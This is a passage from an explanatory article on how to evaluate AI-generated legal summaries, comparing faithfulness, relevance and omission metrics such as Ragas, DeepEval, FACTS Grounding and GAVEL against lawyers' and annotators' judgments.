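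These percentages count answers with at least one serious problem, whereas the faithfulness formula above gives the share of claims that pass. The difference matters most for long answers. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being unsupported, the source would support 98% of claims on average at any length, but the chance of at least one unsupported claim would be 18% in an answer with ten claims and 33% in one with twenty. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and Magesh and colleagues note that longer answers have more chances to include a hallucination.

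The hallucination rate also combines false statements of law with true statements that cite the wrong case. A false statement can lead to bad advice, while a wrong citation may waste an hour of a lawyer's time, or embarrass the lawyer if it reaches a court filing.

The figures are now old, because the researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024, although the published version came out in 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it appears to cover older versions of the products. Another LLRX review, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), describes a fairly consistent improvement with each generation of models. The Vals report of October 2025 also suggests improvement, but it used its own questions and scoring, so its results can't update the 17% or the 33%. Neither figure is reliable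 as a current error rate, but the distinction between a correct answer and a properly cited one is still useful.

### Are human labels strict enough?

Comparing an automated grader with human labels works only if the humans applied the right standard. A summary is usually defined as faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether people apply that rule when they give a whole summary a single label (*Averaging Bias*, 2026).

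Researchers took about 22,000 summaries from four benchmarks, none designed for legal text, and had five language models label each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They then combined the sentence labels in two ways. The minimum applies the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence gives the whole summary a 0, while the mean gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If the people who labeled the summaries were applying the strict rule, their labels should follow the minimum more closely than the mean.

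Human labels usually correlated better with the mean of a model's labels than with the result of the strict rule. This was true for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. On the largest benchmark, the most accurate model's labels had a correlation of 0.47 with human judgment when averaged and 0.39 under the strict rule.

Another possible explanation is that the models made mistakes, since one false alarm pulls the minimum down to 0 but has less effect on the mean. To test this, a human annotator labelled 492 sentences without seeing the models' verdicts. The models disagreed with the annotator on roughly 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this rate is too low to account for the pattern.

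They also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on one benchmark and 40% on another. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, but it is more direct evidence than the correlations because the annotator found specific errors that the original reviewers had missed.

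If the labels are lenient, a grader can score well against them by being lenient too. That would be a serious problem for a contract summary with 19 correct claims and a wrong termination date. The formula at the start of this section has the same weakness because it is also an average, and it would give that summary 0.95. Asking reviewers to label each claim separately should help, as should showing users which claims failed instead of only the overall score.

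### Judges that mark too many errors or too few

Schmidtová and colleagues studied short highlights that a language model had written from hotel descriptions, such as a line about shopping at a nearby mall. LLM judges disagreed widely about how many errors the same highlights contained.

In the first part, they compared automated scores for 120 highlights with the share of people who found an error in each. Counting the words a highlight shared with its description gave a correlation of 0.63, almost as high as the newer entailment model's 0.67. This result probably depends on the task, since a short highlight that stays close to its source will reuse many of its words. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that negation can easily make word-overlap scores misleading, and legal text is full of negations and exceptions.

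In the second part, people and language models marked the exact words that contained errors in 496 highlights. Two sets of human annotations contained 320 and 315 marked errors. GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons, and Gemma 3 marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but accurately.

The human annotations were also a poor standard. Only 24% of the 124 crowd workers passed the attention checks. When experts reviewed a sample of the passages the workers had marked, they found no error in slightly over half. The workers were already marking too much, so GPT-4o's higher count is unlikely to have come from errors they missed.

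All three models are now out of date, and checking a hotel description is much easier than checking a statute. But a law firm choosing a judge today still has to find out whether it flags too many claims or too few. False alarms waste lawyers' time and may lead them to ignore the judge's warnings, while a missed error may leave the wrong filing deadline in an approved summary. The firm can measure both by running the judge on summaries with known errors and on others that lawyers have confirmed are free of errors.

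Rewording the prompt without repeating that test is risky. When Schmidtová and colleagues told the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct highlight, the models marked even more errors.

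## Measuring whether a summary addresses the question

Summary A, which was about notifying the regulator, and Summary D, which answered the manager's question, both got perfect scores on the faithfulness check. To tell them apart, a grader has to compare each summary with the question. Three automated methods make this comparison for answers to questions, and legal professionals in a German study did something similar for summaries of judgments.

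### Rebuilding the question from the answer

Ragas, the toolkit by Es and colleagues, works backwards. If an answer fits its question, someone who sees only the answer should be able to guess what the question was. The inputs are the question and the answer, without the source. The toolkit's documentation, Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, gives these steps:

1. A language model reads the answer and writes questions that it would fit, three by default.
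2. An embedding model turns each of these questions, and the real one, into a vector. This is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between each generated question and the real one, then averages the results.

Answer relevancy = (1/N) × Σ cos(Eᵢ, Eₒ), summed over the N generated questions

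Eᵢ is the vector of a generated question and Eₒ is the vector of the real one. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Say the manager asks, "Do we have to tell our customers about the lost laptop?" The similarities below are made up for illustration.

| Summary | A question the model might write | Similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
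| A: notifying the regulator | When must a firm notify the authority of a data breach? | 0.82, 0.78, 0.74 | 0.78 |
| B: telling customers, with the law wrong | How soon must a firm tell customers about a lost laptop? | 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.90 |
| D: telling customers, with the exception | Must a firm tell customers if the lost data was encrypted? | 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 | 0.86 |

B comes first even though it gets the law wrong, because the metric ignores factual accuracy by design. A's score is more worrying because A is about the wrong party but scores only 0.08 below D. The scores are close because both summaries are about reporting a data breach.

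A single vector often captures a sentence's topic better than who owes what to whom. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) discusses this weakness, including in sentences that swap subject and object. "Must the landlord compensate the tenant?" and "Must the tenant compensate the landlord?" contain the same words. Vectors can also miss negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two near-identical sentences about grant funding, which rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated.

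An answer about the wrong duty can go undetected even with a perfect embedding model. "The firm must report the outage" and "The firm need not report the outage" could both lead the question-writing model to produce "Does the firm have to report the outage?", so the embedding model would have no difference to measure. Generating more questions probably won't help, since they are likely to miss the same distinction. *All for law and law for all* (2025), a study of legal research tools, tried five questions instead of three on a set of contract documents and found almost no difference in the scores.

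In an example from the metric's documentation, a direct answer to "When was the first super bowl?" scores about 0.92, which may be close to the practical maximum. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) applied the metric to a system that answers questions about AI rules in different jurisdictions. Across 49 questions, the average was 0.92 for those about a single entity and 0.75 for those about several jurisdictions. The lower average makes sense because the system sometimes found documents from only one jurisdiction and reported this, which was faithful but didn't complete the comparison. But the score isn't a percentage of the question answered, so 0.75 doesn't mean that the answers covered three quarters of what users asked.

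NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which reproduces the Ragas method, sets the score to 0 if the model flags every generation as noncommittal. This stops evasive answers like "I'm not sure" from earning credit, but a model might also flag "The lease doesn't say", which is sometimes the right answer.

Es and colleagues' own test gives little evidence of how well Ragas detects a summary about the wrong party or duty. They took 50 Wikipedia pages, had ChatGPT write a question about each, and asked two annotators which of two answers was more relevant. Ragas matched the annotators' choice 78% of the time, compared with 95% for faithfulness. Asking ChatGPT for a relevance score from 0 to 10 matched it 52% of the time. But they had produced the weaker answers by telling ChatGPT to answer "in an incomplete manner". The test therefore measures how well Ragas detects incomplete answers, and Summary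 A is a complete answer to the wrong question.

A model can also score high on relevancy but poorly on faithfulness. Daitx and Amar (2025), in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, used both Ragas metrics on visa and admissions questions from the education company where they work. The least faithful model, which often added plausible but unsupported requirements, still ranked high on relevancy.

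One solution is to check the party separately. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a screening system for environmental law enforcement whose reports could cite a wrongly retrieved condition and still count as faithful. The three Ragas metrics and the LLM judge used to grade the reports did not cover this error, so the researchers added a "plant-scope check". For the manager's question, the equivalent could be simply asking an LLM judge whether the summary is about telling customers.

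### Counting the relevant statements

DeepEval, another open-source toolkit, uses a method much closer to the faithfulness check. An LLM splits the answer into statements, and an LLM judge then decides whether each statement is relevant to the question.

Answer relevancy = relevant statements ÷ all statements

This score is easier to interpret than an average of cosines because a reviewer can see which statements the judge rejected and dispute particular decisions. But it depends heavily on how broadly the judge reads the question. If the judge takes the manager to be asking only about customers, all three of Summary A's claims are irrelevant and the summary scores 0. A judge that takes the question to be about data breaches in general could give it 3 out of 3.

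The formula measures precision, so a summary can score well by saying little. "The firm may have to tell its customers" gets a perfect 1.0 because its only statement is relevant, but it tells the manager nothing new. Summary C also scores 1.0 without the encryption exception. If a lawyer added a sentence about the regulator to Summary D, a strict judge would lower its score from 3/3 to 3/4, although many managers would want the warning.

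The statements also count equally, so a harmless aside about the regulator's annual statistics lowers the score as much as a sentence that would lead the manager to follow the wrong duty.

It's hard to say in general whether this method is better than the Ragas one. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compares metrics from both toolkits, and two others, with human ratings of answers to questions about business data. Brabant warns that it is hard to predict how well a metric will suit a particular dataset. For legal answers, LeMAJ compares DeepEval's scores with lawyers' grades.

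### Rejecting answers before checking them

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark assesses relevance before faithfulness. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop vague answers from passing simply because they contain very little that a faithfulness check could reject. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue".

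The benchmark in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (about 20,000 words). The tasks include answering questions, summarizing and rewriting. About 383 of the requests (22.3%) are legal. One is the question "What did the first circuit conclude?", about a document on federal marijuana prosecutions. The people who wrote the requests avoided any that needed expert knowledge or complex reasoning, so the legal ones are probably easier than much of a lawyer's work.

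Three LLM judges compare each response with a baseline response and decide whether it has no issues, minor issues or major issues in following the request. If all three find major issues, the response is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every claim in it. The same three models also check whether the document supports each response, and a judge fails any response that contains an unsupported claim. The final score is the percentage of responses that pass, averaged across the judges.

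The gate made little difference. Jacovi and colleagues report that it lowered scores by 1% to 5%. In their tables, the nine models' average scores fell by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points, and the average ranking changed only at the top, where two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places.

The evidence suggests that the gate missed many responses that ignored the request. On 450 responses with human labels, the three judges were right 67% to 70% of the time. Their published error rates imply that 300 of the 450 had the same label, so a judge that gave every response that label would also have been right 67% of the time.

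The paper doesn't specify which label was rarer. It was probably "ineligible", given how few responses the gate removed. If so, GPT-4o caught only 19% of the ineligible responses, and the gate could catch no more than that because all three judges must agree to remove a response. This leniency was partly deliberate, as Jacovi and colleagues required unanimity because they wanted to remove only the worst responses and keep the benchmark focused on faithfulness.

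Summary A would be harder to judge than the researchers' published examples of ineligible responses, which are all vague, because it is specific and sounds helpful. Summary C would be harder still, because it leaves out an exception and a judge can't detect that without seeing Article 34. The researchers gave the judges only the request, not the document, because the judges' ratings then matched the human labels better.

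Google DeepMind announced a second version in December 2025 (*FACTS Benchmark Suite*, 2025). It keeps the same requests and the gate but now uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, *The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). The highest score at launch was 74.2%, down from 83.6% for the first version. The new judges may simply be stricter, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that models got worse. Cheng and colleagues don't publish scores from before the gate, so readers can't tell whether the gate now has more effect.

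### Lawyers grading pertinence

Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation*, studied summaries in the narrow sense. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest court for civil and criminal cases, often publishes a judgment with "guiding principles", a few sentences on the main legal points. The researchers trained a language model to write these principles, and reviewers compared its output with the official ones.

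The reviewers graded each summary on seven yes-or-no classes:

- Intelligibility: a reader can understand it.
- Language: the German is correct, including the legal terms.
- Pertinence: it contains only necessary information.
- Completeness: it covers every legal aspect of the official version.
- Main focus: it covers at least three quarters of those aspects.
- Correctness: it has no errors in legal reasoning.
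- Superiority: it is better than the official version.

The reviewers were five of the paper's six authors. Two were fully qualified lawyers, and the other three had passed all or part of the first state examination in law. None of the five knew which method had produced which summary. Three reviewers graded each summary, and the majority decided the grade.

The main test applied three methods to 60 judgments. One was LexRank, an older program that copies out the sentences it ranks as most central, here two per judgment. The other two used the same language model, but one added tags to the text to mark things like statutes and court decisions.

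| Method | Pertinent | Complete | Main focus | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexRank | 2% | 2% | 17% | 85% |
| Language model | 23% | 10% | 32% | 82% |
| Language model with tags | 20% | 10% | 42% | 80% |

LexRank scored highest on correctness but was almost never pertinent. This is to be expected, because the sentences it copies from the source are usually correct but rarely address the question. The language model was small even by 2025 standards, so its scores aren't a guide to what current models can do.

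The grading behind the correctness figures was also more lenient than it looks, because reviewers ignored errors in any part of a summary that had no counterpart in the official version. A summary about a different issue could therefore misstate the law and still pass. The researchers did report that some summaries cited decisions or legal literature that didn't exist.

The reviewers agreed least on pertinence. In an earlier trial with 100 judgments and two summaries of each, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several reviewers, was 0.11 for pertinence, 0.28 for correctness and 0.39 for completeness. Kappa was low for pertinence partly because only 56 of the 600 ratings were "pertinent", so two reviewers would agree about 83% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.11 implies that they actually agreed about 85% of the time. The reviewers agreed that most summaries contained unnecessary material,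 but agreed little on which ones did not.

Steffes and colleagues attribute this to the word "necessary". A reviewer can check completeness by looking for each point from the official version, but judging pertinence requires deciding whether something extra is padding or a useful addition. No binding rules govern what guiding principles should contain.

When the researchers combined all seven classes, kappa between pairs of reviewers was much higher, at 0.65 to 0.77. But some of the classes were very easy to judge. Reviewers found the summary intelligible in 591 of the 600 ratings, and no better than the official version in 599. A combined kappa can therefore be high even if reviewers barely agree on what is relevant.

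### When nobody states a question

The German reviewers had no reader's question to grade against, so they used the official guiding principles, and "pertinent" meant close to what the court had chosen to highlight. That is a sensible standard for lower courts and for lawyers looking for new points of law. If the court treated the rules on late appeals as routine, though, the standard is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a late appeal can still succeed.

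The automated methods have more trouble with vague requests. Suppose someone uploads a tenancy statute and types only "Summarise this". A good, specific summary might lead Ragas to generate "How much notice must a landlord give?", which isn't much like "Summarise this". A vague summary that leads it to generate "What is this document about?" could score higher. With DeepEval, nearly every summary could score close to 1.0, because almost any statement about the statute is relevant to a request to summarise it. Under the FACTS instructions, if the user gives no instruction, the judge has to infer whether they want the text completed or want follow-ups.

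In each case the grader has to assume a purpose for the summary, and graders may assume different ones. A tenant facing eviction needs the notice period and any defences. The landlord's accountant may care only about deposits, and a housing charity may want to know what has changed since last year. If one reviewer imagines the tenant and another the accountant, they can agree on what the statute means and still give the same summary opposite grades. More legal training won't resolve that disagreement, but *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* avoids it by naming the reader for each summary.

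If the reader is unknown, graders can reasonably score the importance of the summary's content instead, as SummEval does, as long as nobody takes a high score as evidence that the summary will answer their question.

### Writing the purpose down first

A short brief removes much of the guesswork. For the lost laptop, it could say:

- Reader: a manager at an online retailer, with no legal training.
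- Question: do we have to tell our customers about the lost laptop, which was encrypted?
- Decision: whether to write to them this week.

Summary A clearly fails against this brief. The reader line also means that a summary shouldn't use "data subject" without explaining it, and the decision line makes the exceptions more useful than the history of the GDPR. The same brief can go to an LLM judge or a human reviewer. Someone should write it before anyone sees the summaries, because a person who already likes one summary can easily describe a purpose that fits it.

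A brief can't settle every question of relevance. A strict grader would call a reminder to keep a record of the breach irrelevant, while a good lawyer would probably include it. The brief could allow a sentence on related duties, but someone would still have to decide which duties are related enough to include.

The question may also rest on a mistake. If the manager asks, "How do we meet the 72-hour deadline for telling customers?", the most useful reply is that there is no such deadline. Ragas might mark that reply down, because the questions it generates would be about whether a deadline exists, not how to meet it. A human reviewer who follows the brief too literally could make the same error.

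There isn't much evidence on how far a brief would improve agreement. Es and colleagues' annotators, who had an explicit question, agreed on relevance about 90% of the time, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the German reviewers' kappa of 0.11. The 90% isn't corrected for chance, as kappa is, and picking the better of two answers is much easier when one is deliberately incomplete. A fairer test would give the same summaries to two groups of lawyers, one with the brief and one with only the document, and compare agreement within each group.

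## Finding what a summary leaves out

A grader can learn from the lost-laptop brief what the manager wants to know, but not what a good answer contains. To mark Summary C down for leaving out the encryption exception, the grader must already know that it belongs there.

Omissions are harder to grade than errors because the summary contains no statement for a reviewer to check against the source. Most methods therefore start from a list of what the summary should contain. The list can come from an expert's summary, a standard checklist or the source itself. For a regulation, it can simply be the obligations. Lawyers can also mark omissions directly as they review an answer.

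### Why LLM judges overlook gaps

*AbsenceBench* (2025) gave language models a text and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. The models did poorly, and did worse when fewer parts were missing. One likely cause is that attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other, has no text to act on where a part was removed. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved their results substantially, but a grader can only do that after finding the gaps.

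Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in judges of medical notes. They gave eight versions of an LLM judge pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often the flawed note got the lower score, which would be 0.50 by guessing. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. These judges ran without extended reasoning, so a judge allowed to reason for longer might do better.

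Rewording the prompt or taking several votes made little difference. Having the judge list the facts from the consultation first and then check the note for each one helped more. The best prompt of this kind still flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of notes without one.

Making the list is difficult because not every fact belongs in the summary. When two models graded how much each detail mattered, they barely agreed (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but that comparison also used a different pair of models and more items.

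Experts also disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a program had found in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Of the 141 that at least one clinician considered meaningful, both agreed on only 71. Lawyers may not agree any more often on which of a judgment's reasons a summary should include.

### Matching against an expert's summary

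A grader can use an expert's summary as a ready-made list of what a model's summary should cover. In *Towards an Automated Pointwise Evaluation Metric for Generated Long-Form Legal Summaries*, Tan, Grail and Quartey (2024) of Thomson Reuters Labs used the two- to three-page press summaries that the UK Supreme Court publishes with its decisions. They split both the court's summary and the model's into claims, which they call "points". For each of the court's points, they looked for a matching one in the model's summary.

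Recall is the share of the court's points that have a match, with half credit for a partial match. Matching in the other direction would give precision, but the study concentrates on recall.

Tan and colleagues give the points different weights, because a sentence that lists three factors becomes three points with mostly the same words and would otherwise count about three times as much as it should. They divide the weight of a repeated word among its appearances, so a word that appears once in the original paragraph and three times in the points counts for a third each time.

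They applied the method by hand to seven cases, each with five LLM summaries. They then automated both steps with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested the automated version on the 20 summaries from four of the cases. Its recall scores correlated with the human ones at 0.94 or 0.95, depending on how many examples the prompt included, compared with 0.68 for ROUGE-L. The automated scores were also typically within about four percentage points of the human scores, so they were useful for judging a single summary as well as for ranking several.

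These correlations are very high, but the human scores came from the same splitting and matching procedure. The test therefore measures how well a model can replace the person doing the matching, not whether a lawyer would consider the high-scoring summaries more complete. The sample is also small, with 20 summaries of four cases.

The final scores also make the matching look more reliable than it was. Only about 60% of the pairs the model matched made the same point. Many of the mistakes came from matching one point in the model's summary to several of the court's, so Tan and colleagues added a step that allows each point only one match. After this change, when the program marked one of the court's points as covered, it was right 87% of the time.

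### How large should a claim be?

Methods designed for news often split text into single clauses. Tan and colleagues show why this can fail for law. In their example, a sentence reports that the Court of Appeal rejected the High Court's finding that some online listings were not aimed at UK consumers. Splitting that sentence into clauses gives two claims:

- The Court of Appeal rejected a finding by the High Court.
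- The online listings were not aimed at UK consumers.

The first claim is true but useless, because the reader doesn't know which finding it refers to. The second omits that this was the High Court's view, so it reads as fact even though the higher court rejected it on appeal. A summary that reported the opposite outcome of the appeal could match this claim perfectly.

A similar mistake can turn a possibility into a fact. According to one passage, a court deciding on financial relief may consider whether the applicant has failed to use a right under foreign law. A model trained to split text produced the claim that the applicant *had* failed to use it.

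Tan and colleagues' rules for splitting text into points are a good place for any legal grader to start. Each point names the court, party or statute it comes from. Each factor in a list becomes a separate point, and a reason can be separate from its conclusion. But a conditional sentence stays whole, however long it is, if splitting it would change the meaning, so the 72-hour reporting duty and its section 9 exemption count as one point.

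With larger claims, the grader has to award partial credit if a summary includes the 72-hour rule but not the exemption, and half a point is generous if the exemption decides the reader's case. Smaller claims make the omission easier to see but can misrepresent the law. One compromise is to keep the whole rule as the claim and record separately which condition is missing.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of claim size. An older program that used single clauses had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores, well below 0.94, but it also used much weaker models. Better matching could account for a lot of the improvement.

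### Scoring a lawsuit against a checklist

Lawsuits of the same kind raise many of the same questions, so experts can write one checklist for all of them. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) uses a 26-item checklist for case summaries, developed with legal researchers, that includes the factual basis of the case and the type of lawyers involved. Its grader answers yes or no for each item, and some items count only if they apply to the case.

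Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, turned this list into a more detailed score. They took their cases from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website that publishes US court documents along with summaries by legal experts, who spend one to four hours on each. The grading works like this:

1. An LLM reads the expert's summary and lists every value it finds for each of the 26 items, with the supporting text. It does the same for the model's summary.
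2. An LLM compares the two lists. For an item with one value, such as the filing date, the summary earns 1 if the values are equal, 0.5 if one contains the other and 0 if they differ. For an item with several values, such as the remedies sought, the LLM matches them one by one.
3. The program pools the values from all the items and calculates precision, recall and F1.
4. An LLM takes any text that the checklist doesn't cover, splits it into facts and compares those in the same way.
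5. An LLM rates how similar the two summaries are in style.

Say the expert's summary contains eight values: the filing date, the judge, two parties and four settlement terms. The model's summary has the date, the judge, both parties, one settlement term and a related case that the expert didn't mention. Five of its six values match, so precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Recall is 5/8, or 0.63, and F1 is 0.71.

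Pooling gives more weight to items with more values. If a case has 20 important motions and one settlement deadline, the score will mostly depend on whether the summary lists the motions, even if the reader only needs the deadline.

The fourth step exists because no checklist covers everything. Dou and colleagues found facts outside the 26 checklist items, such as the fact that a case had closed, in 78% of the expert summaries, with an average of 6.8 per summary. The models' summaries rarely included the same extra facts as the experts'. GPT-4.1 had the best F1 for this part, at 17.3 out of 100.

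A fixed checklist also can't suit every reader. The 26 items work for a public record of civil rights litigation, but a prisoner's relative who wants to know whether the prison must now hire more nurses needs only the terms of the court's order. For that reader, a summary could leave out most of the items and still be complete.

### What the checklist found

Dou and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 cases, 83 of them filed in 2025. The models' instructions defined the checklist items. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 of 59.1, precision of 66.6 and recall of 55.3.

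Models did well on simple items. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three items about settlements. The settlement scores are imprecise, because settlement terms appeared in only eight of the 100 cases. Dou and Xu also note on the project's website, *Gavel*, that many models leave out the names of people and organisations.

A model could often find the information that the summaries left out. When a model instead went through the documents in chunks and updated the checklist as it read, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the five best models' summaries, and 37 points higher for settlements. But a checklist can be as long as necessary, while a summary has to be selective. The chunk method also picked up many values that weren't in the expert's summary.

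Scores fell as cases got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was about 10% lower for the longest cases than for the shortest, because its recall dropped while its precision rose slightly, from 63.4 to 68.1. The lengths of the summaries help explain this:

| Length of case documents (tokens) | Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall | Words in its summary | Words in the expert's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 63.6 | 405 | 470 |
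| 64,000 | 58.4 | 426 | 745 |
| 128,000 | 57.6 | 475 | 745 |
| 256,000 | 49.4 | 515 | 1,126 |
| 512,000 | 47.9 | 560 | 1,339 |

The experts wrote almost three times as much about the longest cases as about the shortest, while Gemini wrote only about 40% more. Gemini may have had trouble finding information in half a million tokens, but a 560-word summary also can't include everything that a 1,339-word summary does. A fairer test of reading ability would give the model the same word limit as the expert.

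To check the automated grader, four US undergraduates with basic familiarity with legal cases worked for 160 hours on some of the same tasks. They extracted checklist values from 40 expert summaries, compared pairs of values and rated writing style. When several annotators extracted values from the same summary, the agreement score between their lists was 83.6. GPT-5 scored 72.2 against the human lists, and the best open model scored 69.2.

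The annotators started from GPT-5's extractions and corrected them, which probably favours GPT-5. GPT-5 still scored well below the agreement between annotators, so some mismatches in the benchmark are likely the grader's mistakes. The exercise also can't show whether the checklist contains what lawyers need, because the annotators weren't lawyers and worked from the summaries, not the court documents.

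All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and Dou and Xu's website lists no results for newer ones. An F1 of 59.1 is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

### Do models omit more than they invent?

Dou and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly by leaving out key information, not by hallucinating. They base this on precision being higher than recall for most models, usually by 10 points or more. But precision here depends on what the expert chose to include. In the worked example above, the related case lowered precision even though it may have been real. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision of 66.6 means that about a third of its values had no match in the expert's summary. Some were probably false, and others were true facts that the expert had decided to leave out, so the score doesn't separate false values from irrelevant ones.

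If anything, this means models invented less than the precision figure suggests. Recall has a similar problem. If a summary gives the wrong filing date, the expert's date goes unmatched and recall falls, even though the summary didn't leave the date out. To separate these failures, someone would have to check each unmatched value against the court documents.

The gap between precision and recall also depends on length. GPT-5's summaries averaged 943 words, slightly more than the experts' 885, and its recall was higher than its precision (58.1 against 54.7). In the shortest cases, where model and expert summaries were closest in length, five of the six commercial models had recall at least as high as their precision.

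Short summaries written by people show the same gap. *CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of summary with the official summaries of US Supreme Court opinions. Westlaw's human-written summaries averaged 142 words, against 750 for the official ones. On one word-overlap score, the Westlaw summaries had a precision of 71.5 and a recall of 20.5. The low recall reflects the editors' choice to write short summaries.

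Elaraby and Litman (2025) provide better evidence in *ARC*, where they counted missing and misstated facts separately. They used 1,049 Canadian legal opinions in which annotators had marked the issues, reasons and conclusions. These arguments made up under 8% of the opinions' text but about two thirds of the expert summaries. An LLM split each argument into small facts, and an LLM judge decided whether the summary covered each fact, omitted it or got it wrong.

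Coverage of an argument = facts covered ÷ facts in the argument

The summary's score is the average across arguments. If a summary covers all four facts of one argument and misses the only fact of another, it scores (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Pooling the facts, as GAVEL pools its values, would give 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

Elaraby and Litman told each model to write about as many words as the expert had, which removes most of the length problem. The eight open models omitted 28% to 56% of the important facts and misstated 2% to 6%. Every model omitted about eight or more facts for each one it misstated. The models covered the conclusions of cases better than the issues or reasons.

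This supports a narrower conclusion than the GAVEL paper's. Models omitted important facts far more often than they misstated them. But the method checks only for facts the expert included, so a summary could invent three precedents without losing any marks. A separate faithfulness check would have to catch those.

In a follow-up with newer models, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) found a smaller gap between omissions and misstatements. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B each covered about 74% of the important content. The smaller Qwen3-8B omitted about 30% of the facts and misstated 12%. After training on summaries by Qwen3-14B, it omitted 17% and misstated 9%, a ratio of less than two to one. The two studies may not have used the same judge, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. Within the second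 study, though, training reduced omissions much more than misstatements. As models get better at covering the important points, misstatements may make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The method's agreement with legal experts is moderate. Two experts had rated how well 90 summaries covered the main arguments, and Elaraby and Litman dropped the three summaries on which the ratings differed by more than one point on a four-point scale. On the remaining 87, the automated score correlated at 0.59 with the experts' average rating, compared with 0.54 for a simple word-overlap score. The 0.59 is much lower than the 0.94 that Tan and colleagues report, probably in part because the experts gave an overall rating instead of following the program's own procedure.

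### When the expert's summary isn't the best one

All of these methods treat the expert's summary as the right answer. Heddaya and colleagues tested that assumption by having second- and third-year law students read Supreme Court opinions and rank five summaries of each without knowing who or what had written them. One was the official syllabus, a summary written by a lawyer employed by the Court and approved by the justices. The others came from Westlaw, Oyez (a free legal website), GPT-4, and a small Mistral model trained on official syllabuses.

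The students often ranked GPT-4's summaries above the official ones, especially for clarity, and found about as few factual errors in them as in the official ones. The Mistral model, which was trained to imitate the official style, got higher automatic scores, but the students found at least one error in roughly 20% of its summaries. In one, it wrote that a trial court had struck down the Texas death penalty scheme, when the court had rejected the prisoner's arguments.

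Heddaya and colleagues then compared the students' rankings with rankings from automatic scores, including those from G-Eval, an LLM judge that used GPT-4o in this test. Two of the students' criteria were whether a summary contained all the relevant information and whether it left out irrelevant information. The students had no reader's question, so "relevant" here is closer in meaning to "important".

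| Automatic score | Correlation with "contains the relevant information" | Correlation with "leaves out the irrelevant" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.57 | −0.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| G-Eval, standard "relevance" prompt | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| G-Eval, prompt based on the students' second criterion | 0.51 | 0.06 |

The automatic scores were moderately useful for identifying summaries with the right content but nearly useless for identifying concise ones. Even when Heddaya and colleagues asked the LLM judge specifically about irrelevant material, its rankings matched the students' views on inclusion much more closely than their views on conciseness. A developer who used these scores to improve a summariser could easily end up with longer summaries that lawyers like less.

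The human evidence is limited. Students did 57 readings of 33 cases, and the models are old. But the evidence shows that a low score against an official summary may mean only that the writer made different choices.

An expert's summary can also contain mistakes. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for public research datasets and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. Official court summaries go through more careful review, but a firm that uses an associate's old case notes as its standard should check them first.

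### Working from the source

A lawyer with a new case has no expert summary to compare against, so the list has to come from the documents. Dou and colleagues built an AI agent that searches the court record and fills in the 26 items. Its best version scored 43.5 against the values that people had extracted from the experts' summaries, while GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 when it read all the documents at once. GPT-5 had scored 72.2 when it only had to extract the values from the summaries. The agent's score probably understates how well it did, because some of the values it found in the documents may have been correct but missing from the expert's summary.

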